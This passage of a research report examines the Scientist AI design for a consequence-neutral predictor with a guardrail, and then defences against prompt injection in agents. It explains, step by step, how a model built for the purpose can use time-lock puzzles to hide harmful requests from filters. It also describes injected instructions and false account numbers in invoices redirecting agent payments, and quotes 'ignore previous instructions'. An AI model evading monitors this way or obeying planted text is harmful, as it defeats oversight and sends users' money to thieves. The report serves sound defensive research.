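Someone could also choose among the self-consistent answers openly. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, do this in their design for Scientist AI. Its Predictor estimates probabilities, including the probability of an event if the system were to announce a given number. (How its developers would train it is a separate matter.) Ordinary code outside the Predictor, which they call the Scaffold, then decides what to release:

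1. It looks for numbers that the Predictor would still endorse after taking into account the effect of announcing them.
2. If there are several, it chooses by criteria that the designers have written down and that others can audit, such as the lowest predicted probability of a specified harm.
3. If there are none, it can release the number that comes closest.

In the founder's case, the choice of answer depends on what counts as harm. Suppose that investors would put in £10 million if told the company had a 0.9 chance of success, but £500,000 if told 0.1, and would lose everything if it failed. Their expected loss would be £1 million with the higher forecast and £450,000 with the lower one. The system would therefore answer 0.9 under a rule against business failure, but 0.1 under a rule against investors' losses. Either forecast would be accurate once given, and the founder and her investors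 would have reason to disagree about which one the system should give.

Bengio and colleagues accept that this step involves agency, and they want the choice to be explicit, in code that people can inspect. This improves on an oracle whose answers are selected for reasons nobody knows. It also means that the criterion deserves the same scrutiny an organisation would give a recommendation, including approval from someone entitled to decide whose losses count. A statistician's check that the released number was accurate can't replace that approval.

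### Answering with a set

Heitzig would rather leave nothing to choose, and has the oracle report a set of probabilities instead of one. Readers may narrow a set down, as when an investor who hears "0.3 or 0.4" settles on 0.3 and acts on it. So Heitzig requires a set C to contain exactly the probabilities that can result when people adopt some part of it:

C = { f(C′) : C′ ⊆ C }

Here f(C′) is the chance of the event if people adopt the part C′. The empty set is a part of every set and stands for a refusal to answer. Several sets may satisfy the condition, but a theorem guarantees that one of them lies inside all the others, and the oracle reports that one. For the founder, a program can build it up like this:

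1. If the oracle refuses to answer, her chance is 0.4, so 0.4 belongs in the set.
2. Announcing 0.4 would lead to 0.31, so add 0.31.
3. Announcing 0.31 alone would lead to 0.23, and announcing 0.31 and 0.4 together to 0.27, so add both.
4. Continue until the set stops growing. (Rounding the probabilities ensures that it does.)

The result contains every value from 0.10 to about 0.26 and scattered points up to 0.40. It remains true however it is narrowed down. But it leaves out 0.8 and 0.9, which are also self-consistent, because the process started from 0.4, her chance without an answer, and drifted down. If it had started from 0.85, it would have drifted up towards 0.9. The oracle no longer chooses the answer, but whatever people happened to believe before they asked now affects it as much as the oracle's choice did.

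Heitzig offers an even-handed variant that starts from 0.4 and all three self-consistent answers, and gives the whole range from 0.10 to 0.90. In the example, uncertainty unsettles the founder and pulls the outcome back towards 0.4, so announcing this range leads to a chance of about 0.41. The answer is right, because 0.41 falls within the range, and it treats all the possible futures alike, but an investor could hardly use it. Heitzig calls the choice between the two versions a real modelling decision. The designers have to make it, but they can do so once, before they know which founder will ask.

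Apart from the counterfactual oracle, the methods for finding or choosing a self-consistent answer require knowing how people would react to announcements that nobody makes. This difficulty doesn't appear in the example because a formula is supplied. A hospital with thousands of patients could vary the wording of its warnings and measure the difference, but the founder has one company and will hear one answer. Heitzig leaves open how an oracle should estimate reactions to the answers it doesn't give, and if its estimates are wrong, an answer it reports as self-consistent may not be.

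## A predictor trained without regard to consequences

Using code that people can inspect to choose among self-consistent answers helps little if the system supplying the answers already favours some outcomes. The code that the AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio and colleagues propose is part of a larger design called Scientist AI, the most developed attempt so far to build a system that predicts events without preferring any of them. Bengio and others first proposed the design in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025). According to Be Giant's November 2026 article *How to keep AI in check?*, he founded the non-profit LawZero in Montreal in June 2025 to build it, with $40 million from philanthropic donors.

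Bengio and colleagues worry most about goals that developers never specified. People write to persuade, bargain and deceive, so a model that imitates their text may pick up their goals. Developers then usually train the model further on people's ratings of its answers, which rewards each answer for its effect on the rater.

*The Scientist AI*, LawZero's non-technical account by Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues, divides agency into affordances (what a system can do), goal-directedness and intelligence. The older debate about oracles was mostly about limiting affordances. LawZero wants to limit goal-directedness as well, and leave only the intelligence.

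Fornasiere and colleagues count even a small bias in training as a preference. One of their examples is a classifier trained with double weight on one class. If that class is "cancer" and the developers use the standard scoring method, the classifier will report a true risk of 20% as 33%. The developers may have good reason to fear missed cancers, but the extra weight makes the reported risk false. As in Jeffrey's proposal for scientists, the system should report 20% and let someone else weigh the errors.

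### Storing claims as claims

LawZero would first rewrite the training data, a step it calls *contextualization*. A *factual observation* reports a direct measurement, the output of a program that someone has run, or a proven statement. Every other record becomes a *communication act*, which states that a particular source said something at a particular time and place. For example, "the Earth is flat" becomes "the Flat Earth Society stated in 2025 that the Earth is flat", which is true. If thousands of websites repeated the claim, the system would learn more about the people who make it, but need not assign the claim a higher probability.

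For the invoice, a contextualized record would read "an email received on 3 March gave X as the supplier's account number". The claim that X really is the supplier's number would still be uncertain and have its own probability. Suppose that one in ten emails announcing new bank details is forged. The email alone then supports a probability of 90%. A second email with the same number adds almost nothing, because a thief would send reminders too. Suppose an employee then rings the number on file and the supplier confirms the change. This confirmation is also only a claim, but suppliers would rarely make it if the email were forged. If they confirm 99% of genuine changes and mistakenly confirm 1% of forged ones, the probability rises to 99.9%.

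Advice and moral opinions are also treated as communication acts. "Pay this invoice" becomes "the agent advised the department to pay this invoice", a description that can be true whether or not the advice was good. Bengio and colleagues say that the system is not guaranteed to discover moral truths, if there are any. The same treatment would help with the rat livers, because a record that a certain pathologist called a slide cancerous in 1990 can be accurate even if the pathologist was wrong.

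Plain factual wording also expresses hypotheses whose truth nobody has observed. The system might never learn what a question about the facts means, because outside mathematics and science nearly all its training data would be claims. Bengio and colleagues therefore require the system to consider "*x* is true" among the possible explanations whenever someone claims *x*. They expect the system to favor such explanations, because one fact can explain what many people said in many places, while "she said it" explains only one remark. But "most people believe *x*" can also explain many remarks. When a whole profession shares a mistake, only measurements can distinguish the two explanations, and few measurements may be available. Bengio and colleagues treat the success of this step as an assumption that developers must test.

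Current language models are not good at weighing claims by source. *Hearsay or Fact?* (2026) reports an experiment that changed "learned" to "someone said" while keeping the new information the same. With the second wording, models changed their probabilities less, as they should for hearsay, but more often changed them in the wrong direction. The paper cites a large test by Ashkinaze and others in which models were close to chance at telling reliable sources from unreliable ones, and relied about twice as much on a source's popularity as on its reliability. These findings support LawZero's view that ordinary training on text isn't enough, but they don't show that contextualization would do better. Bengio and colleagues give requirements for contextualization but no algorithm that meets them.

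### Estimating probabilities

In the second stage, LawZero would train the *Predictor*, a neural network that receives a question *y* and some context *x* and returns a probability. Its target is the answer that an ideal reasoner would reach by starting from a broad prior, meaning the probabilities it assigns before seeing any data, and updating on the whole dataset D:

Q(y | x) ≈ P(y | x, D)

Q is the Predictor's answer and P is the ideal answer. Bengio and colleagues call the Predictor *honest* if its answers depend only on the prior, the data and the kinds of hypothesis it can consider, and not on the consequences of those answers. An honest Predictor can still be wrong, for example when it has little data.

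A second component, the *Explainer*, suggests statements that might bear on the question. The Predictor estimates how likely each statement is, and the system averages over several sets of statements to get a better answer. Users can also read the statements as an explanation. Fornasiere and colleagues think that the component that generates ideas needn't be neutral, as long as a neutral one evaluates them. They compare this to proof systems in computer science, in which a limited but trustworthy verifier can use a powerful but untrusted prover.

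Bengio and colleagues pay special attention to confident mistakes. At one setting of their definition of such a mistake, the Predictor fails if it gives a probability above 95% when the ideal answer is below 90%, or below 5% when the ideal answer is above 10%. They prove that these failures become vanishingly rare with enough training. But the proof assumes that the Predictor's answers converge on the ideal ones for nearly all the questions users will ask, and the result follows easily from that assumption.

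### Releasing or withholding the answer

In the third stage, the Scaffold's code decides whether to release the Predictor's answer. People first specify a harmful event H. The Scaffold asks the Predictor how likely H is if the answer goes out and how likely it is if the system stays silent, and compares the two in *log-odds*, the logarithm of p / (1 − p):

increase in risk = log-odds of H if released − log-odds of H if withheld

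If the increase reaches a threshold, the system gives no answer. The same check can screen an agent's actions. In Lu and Bengio's example, an agent proposes to install a software patch, and the Predictor estimates how likely the patch is to repair the vulnerability, interrupt an essential service or introduce a new weakness. Depending on the estimates, the code allows the patch, requires more checks or human approval, or switches to a safer option.

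In this report's terms, this is a promotion rule, and it combines two of the answers to how outputs should be governed. The Predictor must be accurate regardless of the consequences of its answers, but those consequences alone determine whether an answer is released. Bengio and colleagues admit that choosing H is very difficult, and that a definition able to withstand a powerful optimiser would arguably solve the whole problem of aligning AI with human interests. They can use a less perfect definition because H affects only the guardrail and the analysis, and no part of the system learns to pursue or avoid it.

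Using log-odds is a debatable value judgement. Suppose the threshold is a doubling of the odds. An answer that raises the risk of harm from 1 in 10,000 to 3 in 10,000 triples the odds, so the system withholds it. In another context, an answer that raises the risk from 10% to 15% multiplies the odds by only 1.6, so the system releases it, although it adds 250 times as much risk. A rule based on the consequences of errors, like the one for biopsies, would be stricter about the second answer. Designers could vary the threshold with the context, which Bengio and colleagues leave to future work. They also assume that withholding an answer is the cautious choice, which may not be true for a hospital that relies on violence flags.

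### What consequence-invariant training forbids

The founder's oracle had an incentive to steer events because its score depended on them. *Consequence-invariant training* removes that dependence. Nothing in the training may reward, penalise, rank or select a Predictor because of what its answers cause, or because of what the developers expect or want them to cause. This rules out several common practices:

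- training on users' approval of the answers, or on how well things went for the people who followed them
- releasing several versions and keeping the one whose forecasts did best
- feeding the results of released answers back into the same training run.

The Predictor may still learn to forecast consequences, including those of its own answers. Its developers may add later events to the dataset for a new training run, as ordinary records. But they must not let the results of deployment determine which Predictor they build next. A company could find this rule hard to follow. If customers complain that the forecasts are gloomy and the company returns to a more cheerful version, it has selected a Predictor for its effect on customers.

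Bengio and colleagues also define consequence invariance mathematically. The definition involves swapping possible futures that are equally likely under the prior, while leaving the past unchanged. Training is consequence-invariant if it treats a Predictor and its swapped counterpart the same way.

Their example applies this symmetry to a finished Predictor. A number starts at 0 and moves up or down by 1 at each step. The chance of moving up equals whatever probability the Predictor announces, provided it is between 1/4 and 3/4, so every forecast in that range is accurate. A Predictor could therefore steer the number towards 10 by announcing 3/4 whenever the number was below 10 and 1/4 whenever it was above, and still be accurate. The symmetry prevents this. Up and down are interchangeable, so a Predictor that announces 3/4 at 5 must announce 1/4 at −5. It can't push the number up from both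 places, so it can't steer towards 10 from every position.

It could still steer towards 0, which is its own mirror image. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge this gap and say the protection depends on how many such symmetries the situation has. Real situations may have few obvious ones. It is also hard to tell from a system's answers whether its training met the definition, so an outside auditor would probably need the training code and records of how the developers chose between versions.

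### The safety bound

Removing the reward for steering events doesn't guarantee that the Predictor won't steer them. Training starts from a random network and passes through many imperfect ones, and a dangerous one could turn up by accident. Bengio and colleagues call a Predictor *dangerous* if using it behind the guardrail would raise the log-odds of H, over the whole period of use, by more than a limit that people have set. Their main theorem is

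probability that training yields a dangerous Predictor ≤ C_bad × R_shell

A network's *loss* measures how far its answers are from the ideal ones. Among all the networks that random initialisation could produce, some fraction at each level of loss is dangerous. R_shell is the largest of these fractions, and C_bad is the largest factor by which training multiplies the fraction at any level. If, at every level, at most one network in a million is dangerous, and training makes dangerous ones at most a thousand times as common, the probability of ending up with one is at most one in a thousand. If training can make them a million times as common, the bound is 1, which is uninformative.

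The proof is short. At each level of loss, the dangerous fraction after training is at most C_bad times the fraction before training, which is at most R_shell, so the average over all levels is at most C_bad times R_shell. The strength of this bound depends on the size of the two factors, which Bengio and colleagues support with arguments but do not prove.

They expect R_shell to be tiny because serious harm takes many coordinated mistakes. In their example, serious harm occurs only if a guardrail for a mental-health chatbot overlooks gradual manipulation at 100 critical moments in each of 100 conversations. If 1% of the Predictors at some level of loss make any particular one of these 10,000 mistakes, and the mistakes are independent, the fraction that make all of them is 0.01 to the power of 10,000, or 1 in 10^20,000. They offer this calculation only to give a sense of scale, and the theorem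 doesn't assume independence.

The mistakes are unlikely to be independent, though. A useful Predictor applies what it learns in one conversation to the next, so a single error, such as treating slow manipulation as harmless, could produce all 10,000 mistakes. If 1% of Predictors learned that error, the fraction making all 10,000 mistakes would be 1%. Bengio and colleagues partly address this by requiring training to include a fair share of questions about harm, so that a Predictor with such an error would have a higher loss. But the bound has to hold at every level of loss, and they accept that it weakens if the training barely penalises the harmful mistakes.

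The argument about C_bad is that consequence-invariant training contains no signal pointing towards dangerous Predictors, so any concentration on them must come from accidental correlations. Nobody can calculate either factor directly. Sampling random networks won't help much at low loss, because a random network is almost never accurate. Researchers could search for dangerous Predictors. Finding many would refute the claim that R_shell is small, but failing to find any wouldn't establish it.

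| Claim | Status |
|---|---|
| The ideal answers are themselves consequence-invariant | Proved |
| The bound holds if training multiplies the dangerous fraction by at most C_bad | Proved |
| Confident mistakes become rare | Proved, assuming that the Predictor converges on the ideal answers |
| The Predictor understands factual questions as people mean them | Assumed, with informal arguments |
| R_shell and C_bad are small | Argued |
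| The ideal Predictor would be safe behind the guardrail | Assumed, and to be checked for each use |

The last assumption matters because answers that are harmless individually can add up to a large risk. If 1,000 answers each raised the odds of harm by 1%, and the effects multiplied, the odds would end up about 21,000 times as high. Bengio and colleagues suggest giving the system a total risk budget for all its answers.

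The theorem also measures danger relative to the ideal answers, which may differ from the truth. If the dataset contains no sign of a new kind of fraud, a Predictor that misses it still counts as safe.

### What the designers leave out

Bengio and colleagues limit their claims to harm that arises because the Predictor itself has come to pursue a goal. They exclude errors caused by too little data or computing power, though these could also do great damage. They also exclude misuse, which accuracy does nothing to prevent.

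To limit misuse, Fornasiere and colleagues propose restricting access and having any public version answer questions about facts but not about how people would behave. Otherwise, someone who wants to make LSD could ask what an expert chemist would do in their position. Almost any recommendation can be presented this way, as a prediction of what experts would choose, and the ban would close that loophole. But it would also rule out the network that predicts clinicians' choices for breast cancer patients, along with many ordinary forecasts about customers, voters and markets. The guardrail itself has to predict what people will do with an answer, so the restriction must apply to users and can't be built into the Predictor.

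The formal argument also doesn't cover prompt injection. Bengio and colleagues expect contextualization to help, since the system would treat "ignore previous instructions" as something a document contained. They don't claim this would stop attacks on the rewriting step.

The argument doesn't cover agents built on top of the Predictor either, or several Predictors that interact. This is a large omission, because an agent that uses the Predictor to find the most effective plan has a goal, even if the Predictor was trained without regard to consequences, and the guardrail would have to catch the agent's bad plans.

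The last gap is that the system may have beliefs it can't put into words. A network might pick up a pattern in the pixels of forged invoices that corresponds to no statement in its language. The Explainer couldn't mention the pattern, so the Predictor's stated reasons could look sound even though its answer depended on the pattern. Getting a model to report what it represents internally is a general problem called *eliciting latent knowledge*, and Bengio and colleagues consider it only partly solved. They argue that hidden beliefs would cause serious harm only through many coordinated mistakes, so the argument again depends on the size of R_shell.

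### Whether a separate filter can work

According to Be Giant, Scientist AI will first be used to monitor other companies' systems, such as Claude and Gemini, and block actions that are too likely to cause harm. *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch et al., 2025) proves that some models can defeat any filter of certain kinds, and applies this criticism to Scientist AI by name.

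They begin with a filter that reads prompts before an untrusted model does. It must let ordinary prompts through and run much faster than the model, since people could otherwise use the filter and do without the model. It can test the model in advance but can't fully inspect its internals while in use. The attack relies on a *time-lock puzzle*, which is quick to set but slow to solve:

1. The attacker multiplies two secret prime numbers to get *n*, picks a number *r*, and sets the puzzle of finding the remainder when r^(2^t) is divided by *n*.
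2. Anyone who doesn't know the primes has to square *r* and take the remainder *t* times in a row, and using more computers at once doesn't help. The attacker knows the primes and can take a shortcut.
3. The attacker uses the solution as a key to encrypt a harmful request.
4. A program that writes ordinary prompts makes random choices between words. The attacker lets the puzzle and the encrypted request determine those choices, so the result looks like any other prompt.
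5. The model, which somebody has built for the purpose, works back from the words to the puzzle, solves it, decrypts the request and obeys.

For example, with primes 7 and 11, *n* is 77. If *r* is 2 and *t* is 10, the slow method takes ten squarings and ends at 16. The attacker's shortcut is to divide 2^10 = 1,024 by (7 − 1) × (11 − 1) = 60, which leaves a remainder of 4, and then compute 2^4, which is also 16. With primes hundreds of digits long, the attacker can choose *t* so that the model has time to solve the puzzle but the filter doesn't.

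The result assumes that such puzzles exist, which cryptographers widely believe but haven't proved. If the model and the attacker share a secret key, or the model has a public key, the attack works even against filters much more powerful than the model. Filters that rewrite prompts are also vulnerable. Ball and colleagues show that if a hidden watermark can survive a certain kind of editing, a hidden instruction can survive it too.

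Another theorem covers filters that read the model's answers. For any model, there is a second one, about as fast, whose harmful answers no efficient filter can tell apart from the first model's harmless ones. The proof uses an unusual definition of harm, in which an answer is harmful if solving a puzzle hidden in it reveals something harmful. Ball and colleagues intend this to represent harm that only becomes apparent in the world. Their example is a complex business plan that cuts costs by subtly steering the company away from certain kinds of client.

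These theorems prove that bad models can exist, but not that any real model is like them. Ball and colleagues grant that their models are contrived, but reply that contrived weaknesses in cryptography have often led to real attacks, such as the one that took more than $60 million from contracts on the Ethereum network in 2016.

The theorems don't affect the safety bound, which concerns whether the Predictor acquires goals of its own, but they are a problem for the guardrail even if the Predictor is honest. Suppose 2% of a model's answers conceal harm and nobody can tell which. A perfectly calibrated Predictor would report a 2% risk for each answer. Depending on its threshold, the guardrail would then release every answer or block every answer, so it couldn't separate the harmful ones from the rest.

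Ball and colleagues add that if the guardrail has to be as intelligent as the system it supervises, as Bengio and others accepted in 2025, there seems little reason to use the untrusted system. One reply, based on the comparison with proof systems, is that checking a proposal can take much less work than finding it. Another is that a Predictor can't write the software or book the flights by itself. But where checking is as hard as finding, a company would have to pay for two equally capable systems. Bengio and colleagues don't discuss these results in their 2026 paper.

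For many ordinary tasks, the guardrail can avoid the problem by judging the action and ignoring the prompt. If a thief hides an instruction in an invoice, the theft still requires a transfer to an unconfirmed account, and a simple program can block such transfers without understanding the invoice. The theorem about answers matters most where the harm is hard to recognise even in the finished answer, as with the business plan. Ball and colleagues conclude that in some situations the only way to judge an action's harm is to carry it out, and that alignment may require combining intelligence and judgement in one system. Their proofs support the first conclusion better than the second, because a model with good judgement built in would face the same puzzles in other models' answers.

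### The state of the work in December 2026

By early December 2026, LawZero appeared not to have published a trained Scientist AI or any test results from one. Bengio and colleagues report no experiments in their July 2026 paper, and Lu and Bengio were still writing of "design requirements" in September. Fornasiere and colleagues say the work is under way, with tests of each component at increasing scale.

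The project has money and computing power. In July, LawZero (2026) announced a donation of computing resources from the chip company NVIDIA for training and evaluating the main components. LawZero also says Canada and Germany committed up to C$300 million in September. Be Giant reports that the organisation plans to demonstrate its first working products in 2027.

Training may be expensive, because the Predictor would be trained from scratch on contextualized data instead of adapted from an existing language model. Bengio and colleagues argue that training on contextualized data loses no ability in principle, since the rewritten data contain everything in the original text and more, but they haven't tested whether a Predictor would match current models in practice. As a cheaper experiment, they suggest training an existing language model further on contextualized data with their objective,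 then comparing its safety and reasoning with the original's. They also propose testing a model with pairs of questions that differ only in whether they ask if something is true or if somebody said it. If the model gave nearly the same probability to "X is the supplier's account number" as to "the email says that X is the supplier's account number", contextualization would have failed at its main task.

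## Instructions and false facts hidden in what an AI reads

An AI agent that handles invoices reads whatever the senders put in them, including text addressed to the agent. LawZero's plan to record statements as claims rather than facts may eventually help, but companies need to protect the models they already use. Since 2023, programmers have built defences that treat descriptions and commands differently. The component that reads an outsider's document can report what it found, but it can't issue commands to the rest of the system. These defences are a practical test of separate rules for descriptions and commands, and researchers have measured their benefits and drawbacks.

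### One sequence of text

A language model receives its instructions and its material as a single sequence of text. Jacob, Alghamdi and colleagues (2025), in *Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation*, write this as

output = F(p ‖ d)

Here F is the model, p is the instruction, d is the material, and ‖ means joining the two end to end. If p asks for the amount due on an invoice, and the invoice contains an instruction to the agent, the model receives both instructions in one text and may follow either. In *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* (2025), the programmer Simon Willison explains that he named prompt injection after SQL injection, an older attack in which text typed into a web form runs as a database command. He knew of no reliable way to make a model follow instructions in one kind of text while treating another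 purely as material.

A model's text leads to actions because ordinary software scans it for requests in an agreed format, such as a request to search the user's email. The software carries out each request and adds the result to the model's next prompt. An attacker doesn't need to know the format, because he can write an order in plain English and the model will turn it into a request. If one model summarises the invoice and a second decides what to pay, the summary may repeat the order and so put it in the second model's prompt. Security specialists call a program that someone tricks into misusing its authority a *confused deputy*. Here the thief, who has no right to make payments from the company's account, tricks an agent that does.

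A visitor to a car dealer's website typed instructions that changed how its chatbot replied, and got it to agree to sell a Chevrolet for a dollar. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) cites this well-known case as an example of how such attacks can embarrass a company. The damage was limited because the chatbot could only produce text. The paper also cites a flaw, listed in the US National Vulnerability Database in 2024, in a tool that answers questions about databases and draws charts by running code that a model has written. A crafted question could make the tool run an attacker's code. In both cases the attacker could type the instructions directly, whereas a thief who hides them in an invoice doesn't need access to the agent.

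### Training models to rank text

Developers can train a model to give some text less authority than other text. OpenAI describes the ranking it wants in its Model Spec, a public document about how its models should behave. Instructions can come from OpenAI, developers who build products on its models, and users. The spec's *chain of command* gives each instruction a level of authority, which determines what the model should do when instructions conflict. Under versions from 2024 and 2025, models should by default treat instructions in quoted text, attached files or tool results as information rather than as commands to follow.

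OpenAI revised the document on 29 October 2026. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), the revision updates the chain of command and adds a subsection on how conversations, memories and other context should inform a model's understanding of what people want. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the two versions and found them similar in philosophy and practice. Instructions in documents and tool results therefore probably still have no authority by default.

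The new subsection is about evidence, though, which can mislead a model without containing any instructions. For example, an email might falsely say that the finance director always wants a certain supplier's bills paid the same day. A model that infers its user's wishes from context might then pay those bills early.

Training makes a model more likely to respect the ranking but can't guarantee it. Some developers add detectors that look for attacks in incoming text. Willison considers a detector that catches 99% of attacks a failure, because attackers will look for the 1% that get through. Jacob and colleagues say that attackers who adapt to a detector or a specially trained model can often defeat it. Detectors that block harmless text are also a problem. *Intent-Aware Protection for AI Agents* (2026) mentions a set of harmless prompts, full of words common in attacks, for measuring how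 often this happens.

A low attack success rate in one test is also weak evidence of a low rate in the next. In *Exploring the Hidden Cost of the World Around AI Agents* (2026), hidden instructions in the body of an email made agents fail 3.6% of the tasks they otherwise completed, while hidden instructions in a text message made them fail 24.3%.

### Separating the reader from the actor

Willison (2023), in *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants*, proposed a design that assumes attackers will fool the model that reads outside text. A *privileged* model takes the user's request and can use tools, but never sees outside text. A *quarantined* model reads outside text but has no tools. Between them is a controller, an ordinary program that stores the text and refers to it by name. A request to summarise the latest invoice would work like this:

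1. The privileged model asks for the invoice. The controller fetches it, stores it as $VAR1 and tells the privileged model only that name.
2. The privileged model asks for a summary of $VAR1. The controller gives the invoice to the quarantined model and stores the summary as $VAR2.
3. The privileged model tells the controller to display $VAR2, and the user reads it.

The model that can act on instructions never reads any that the invoice contains. Willison allows one exception, for when the quarantined model has to choose from a fixed list of categories. The controller can then check that the answer is on the list and pass it to the model that can act.

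Willison himself called the solution "pretty bad". It makes a system more complicated to build and worse to use, and a single programming mistake that lets outside text reach the privileged model makes it useless. An attacker can also persuade the user to copy the text into that model by hand. He had even less faith in asking people to approve every action, because he expected them to start clicking "OK" without reading.

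Later experiments support the separation. In *Agent Privilege Separation in OpenClaw* (2026), Cheng and Tsao of the security company Trend Micro tested 649 attacks that had all succeeded against a single agent on OpenClaw, an open-source agent platform. When they gave reading and acting to separate agents, two attacks (0.31%) still succeeded. When they only converted the outside text into labelled fields, without separating the agents, 92 (14.18%) succeeded. A labelled field can still contain a sentence, which probably explains much of the difference. No attacks succeeded when they used both measures. But new attacks designed for the two-agent system might do better.

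### Fixing the plan before reading

*Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025), by Google DeepMind researchers, points out a gap in the two-model design. Suppose a user asks the assistant to send Bob a document, and Bob's address is in some meeting notes. The privileged model can't read the notes, so the quarantined model has to find the address. An instruction hidden in the notes can make it return the attacker's address instead. The privileged model then sends the document, as the user asked, but to the false address, without ever having read the hidden instruction.

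The researchers' own system, CaMeL, adds two protections, which Willison explains. Before either model reads any outside text, the privileged model writes its whole plan as a short program. A special interpreter then runs the program and labels each value with its origin and with who may read it. Anything derived from an email inherits the email's label. The company writes policies that use these labels. For an invoice, they might work as follows:

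1. The user asks the agent to pay this morning's invoice from a supplier. The privileged model writes a plan to fetch the invoice, extract the amount and account number, and pay.
2. The quarantined model extracts an account number, and the interpreter labels it as coming from an email.
3. The policy allows automatic payment only to accounts from the supplier file. The number has the wrong label, so the interpreter asks the user before paying.

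*Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) compares CaMeL with a sandbox, which limits what a program can connect to. A sandbox that lets an agent send email will also let it send a plausible email full of confidential data. CaMeL can check where the data came from before it allows the email. But somebody has to write the policies and keep them up to date. Willison has worked in application security for two decades and still finds such rules hard to think through.

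Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe six designs, including these two, based on the principle that once an agent has read untrusted text, that text must be unable to trigger any action with harmful effects. They think general-purpose agents built on current language models are unlikely to offer reliable guarantees, so each design limits what an agent can do.

| Design | How it limits the agent | What an attacker can still do |
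|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model picks from preset actions and never sees their results | Nothing through the results |
| Plan then execute | The model lists its actions before reading outside text | Change the contents of an action, such as the body of an email |
| Map-reduce | A separate model reads each document and gives a restricted answer | Falsify the answer about that document |
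| Dual LLM | The model with tools sees only the names of stored texts | Falsify the stored texts |
| Code then execute | The model writes a program in advance, which calls tools and other models | Falsify the values that the program uses |
| Context minimisation | The system removes the user's prompt before the model writes its reply | Influence what happens before the removal |

Context minimisation would suit the car dealer. The chatbot would turn the customer's question into a database search for current offers, and the system would then delete the question. The model would write its reply with the offers in its context but not the customer's instructions. Most of the other designs let the attacker supply a false value.

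They also reduce the number of tasks an agent can complete, mainly because the agent can't change its plans in response to what it reads. *Bounded Agents* (2026) reports that its own enforcement layer lowered task completion by 8.6 percentage points in interactive use on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which agents use tools such as email and calendars. *An AI Agent Execution Environment to Safeguard User Data* (2026) describes GAAP, a system that lets the agent plan in several rounds. If users are assumed to approve every disclosure of their data, GAAP's structure caused failures in about 4% of tasks across AgentDojo and a second benchmark, AgentDyn. CaMeL completed fewer AgentDojo tasks than GAAP, and reportedly none in AgentDyn, probably because it can't handle tasks that develop beyond the first prompt.

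Agents that operate a computer by looking at the screen are even harder to protect this way. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) had a model write a complete plan without seeing the screen, with branches for everything it might encounter, such as an open browser or a cookie notice. The average plan contained about 41 function calls and 40 branches, compared with 5 and 4 for AgentDojo. In a given run, about half the steps were unused fallbacks. The protected agents kept at most 57% of the performance of the best unprotected models, although some smaller models improved by up to 19%. A company would accept such a loss only if it valued the protection highly, and it might do better to give the agent fewer permissions.

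### How much an answer can carry

Jacob and colleagues recover some of the lost usefulness by extending Willison's exception for fixed categories. In their design, the reading model may pass on whole numbers, decimals, yes-or-no answers and choices from a fixed list, but no free text. This limits how much information can get through, because a field with *n* possible values can carry at most log₂ *n* bits, where one bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question.

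| Field | Possible values | Most it can carry |
|---|---|---|
| Is this document an invoice? | 2 | 1 bit |
| Type of document, from a list of eight | 8 | 3 bits |
| Score from 0 to 10 | 11 | 3.5 bits |
| Eight-digit account number | 100 million | 26.6 bits |
| 200 characters of text (26 letters and spaces) | 27²⁰⁰ | 951 bits |

A yes-or-no field can't hold an instruction to email the customer list to a stranger, and a program can check that an answer fits the field without understanding the document it came from. The low-bandwidth oracle also works by limiting how much an output can carry, though the concern there was messages from the AI itself rather than from an outsider.

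The limit must apply to the whole reply, because a long enough number or list of short answers can encode any sentence if the model that receives it works out the code. Jacob and colleagues therefore keep lists short. A short list of options also lets designers look at every answer an attacker could choose. With eight document types, they can ask what would happen if the reader picked the wrong one each time, but they can't do this for a hundred million account numbers.

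In an example from Beurer-Kellner and colleagues, an agent has to find the files that contain this month's invoices and email them to the accounts department. If one model reads everything and also sends the email, a single file can contain instructions to send other files to an attacker. In the safer version, a separate model reads each file and reports only whether it is an invoice. An attacker can then at most get a malicious file counted as an invoice, which they could also do by replacing it with an actual invoice.

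Jacob and colleagues built three agents, with and without the restriction:

| Agent | Attacks that succeeded, without and with it | Tasks completed, without and with it |
|---|---|---|
| Online shopping | 31.7% and 0% | 21.8% and 22.4% |
| Arranging meetings | 63.0% and 0% | 90.0% and 91.0% |
| Fixing software bugs | 98.9% and 0% | 68.3% and 45.0% |

The restriction did not hurt performance in two of the three cases because the reading model could put the useful information into narrow fields. To arrange a meeting, the acting model mostly needs to know which of a limited number of time slots suit the other person. But much of a bug report's value is in the explanation, and the reading model could pass on only the type of bug, the file and the line numbers, not the reporter's account of what went wrong. The protected agent fixed 81 of 180 bugs, while the unprotected one fixed 123.

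The designers still found ways to pass on a little more information. A planning model that had seen only the restricted fields wrote three repair plans. Another model, which had read the original report, chose the best one but could return only that plan's number. The choice carried less than two bits, so an instruction in the report could at most make the model choose the worst of the three plans, none of which the attacker had written.

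This method should work well for invoices, since amounts, dates and account numbers are all short. It would not work well for a letter disputing an invoice, because the department needs to know the supplier's reasons.

### A false fact that commands nothing

A thief can redirect a payment by putting his own account number on an invoice, without writing any instructions to the AI agent that processes it. The agent pays him because its plan is to pay the account on the invoice and the number has the expected eight digits. Jacob and colleagues don't count this as prompt injection, and they acknowledge that their method doesn't prevent manipulation through false information.

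Foerster and colleagues explain the limit by distinguishing two kinds of security. *Control flow integrity* means outsiders can't change which actions the agent takes, in what order or under what conditions. *Data flow security* means they can't corrupt the values those actions use, such as the recipient of a payment. Separating the reader from the actor provides control flow integrity, but the values still come from material an attacker may have written.

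A narrow field doesn't help here if the thief's account number fits in it. An eight-digit field can carry about as much information as five or six letters, which is too little for an instruction but enough to identify any account. A narrower field that lets the agent choose only among the 200 accounts in the supplier file would work better. It carries less than eight bits, and the thief's account isn't one of the options. The reading model could still pick the wrong supplier, but the money would go to a company the department knows.

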